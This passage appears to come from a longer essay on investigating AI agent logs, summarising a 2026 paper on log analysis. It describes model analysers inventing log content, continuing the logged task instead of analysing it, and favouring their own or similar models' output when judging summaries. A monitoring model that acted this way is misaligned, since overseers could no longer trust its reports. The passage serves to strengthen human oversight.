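*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR and several other organisations, recommends that people read some of the logs themselves before automating anything. Investigators will be tempted to have another AI model summarise the logs, because those of AI agents can run to thousands of pages. The paper also reports that a keyword search for refusals by AI agents missed those in unexpected wording. A search for signs of confusion among operators could easily miss "is the test copy done?", because the operator who typed it was not confused.

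Models can find such passages, but they make mistakes that matter in an investigation. Dubois and colleagues warn that a model sometimes reports content that is clearly not in the log. It may overlook details in the middle of a long transcript, or continue the task in the transcript instead of analysing the transcript. Some models also favour their own output or that of similar models. This is a particular concern if the model that wrote a summary for the operator later judges whether that summary was misleading.

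In their worked example, a model sorted agents' behaviour into four categories of refusal with 99 percent accuracy on 400 samples. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise in text, unlike false beliefs. Even with the same accuracy, a search for something rare would produce many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 10,000 sessions contain a serious misreading. A model that is right 99 percent of the time would find nearly all of them but also flag about 100 harmless sessions, so only one in six flagged sessions would contain a misreading.

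A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. If the model's input shows that the deletion was a disaster, the model may select the hurried moments and leave out the rest, as the investigators of the Cali crash did. It may also paraphrase the operator's question without the words "test copy", which would remove the strongest evidence for A.

Using the model as a search tool is safer. The investigator can withhold the outcome from the model and ask it for passages that support each rival belief, with their exact wording, times and line numbers. A person then checks every passage against the original log and reads the surrounding text. That check can't reveal what the model missed, so someone also needs to read a random sample of the passages it did not select. Dubois and colleagues recommend comparing the model's results with human labels, and doing so again whenever the model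 changes.
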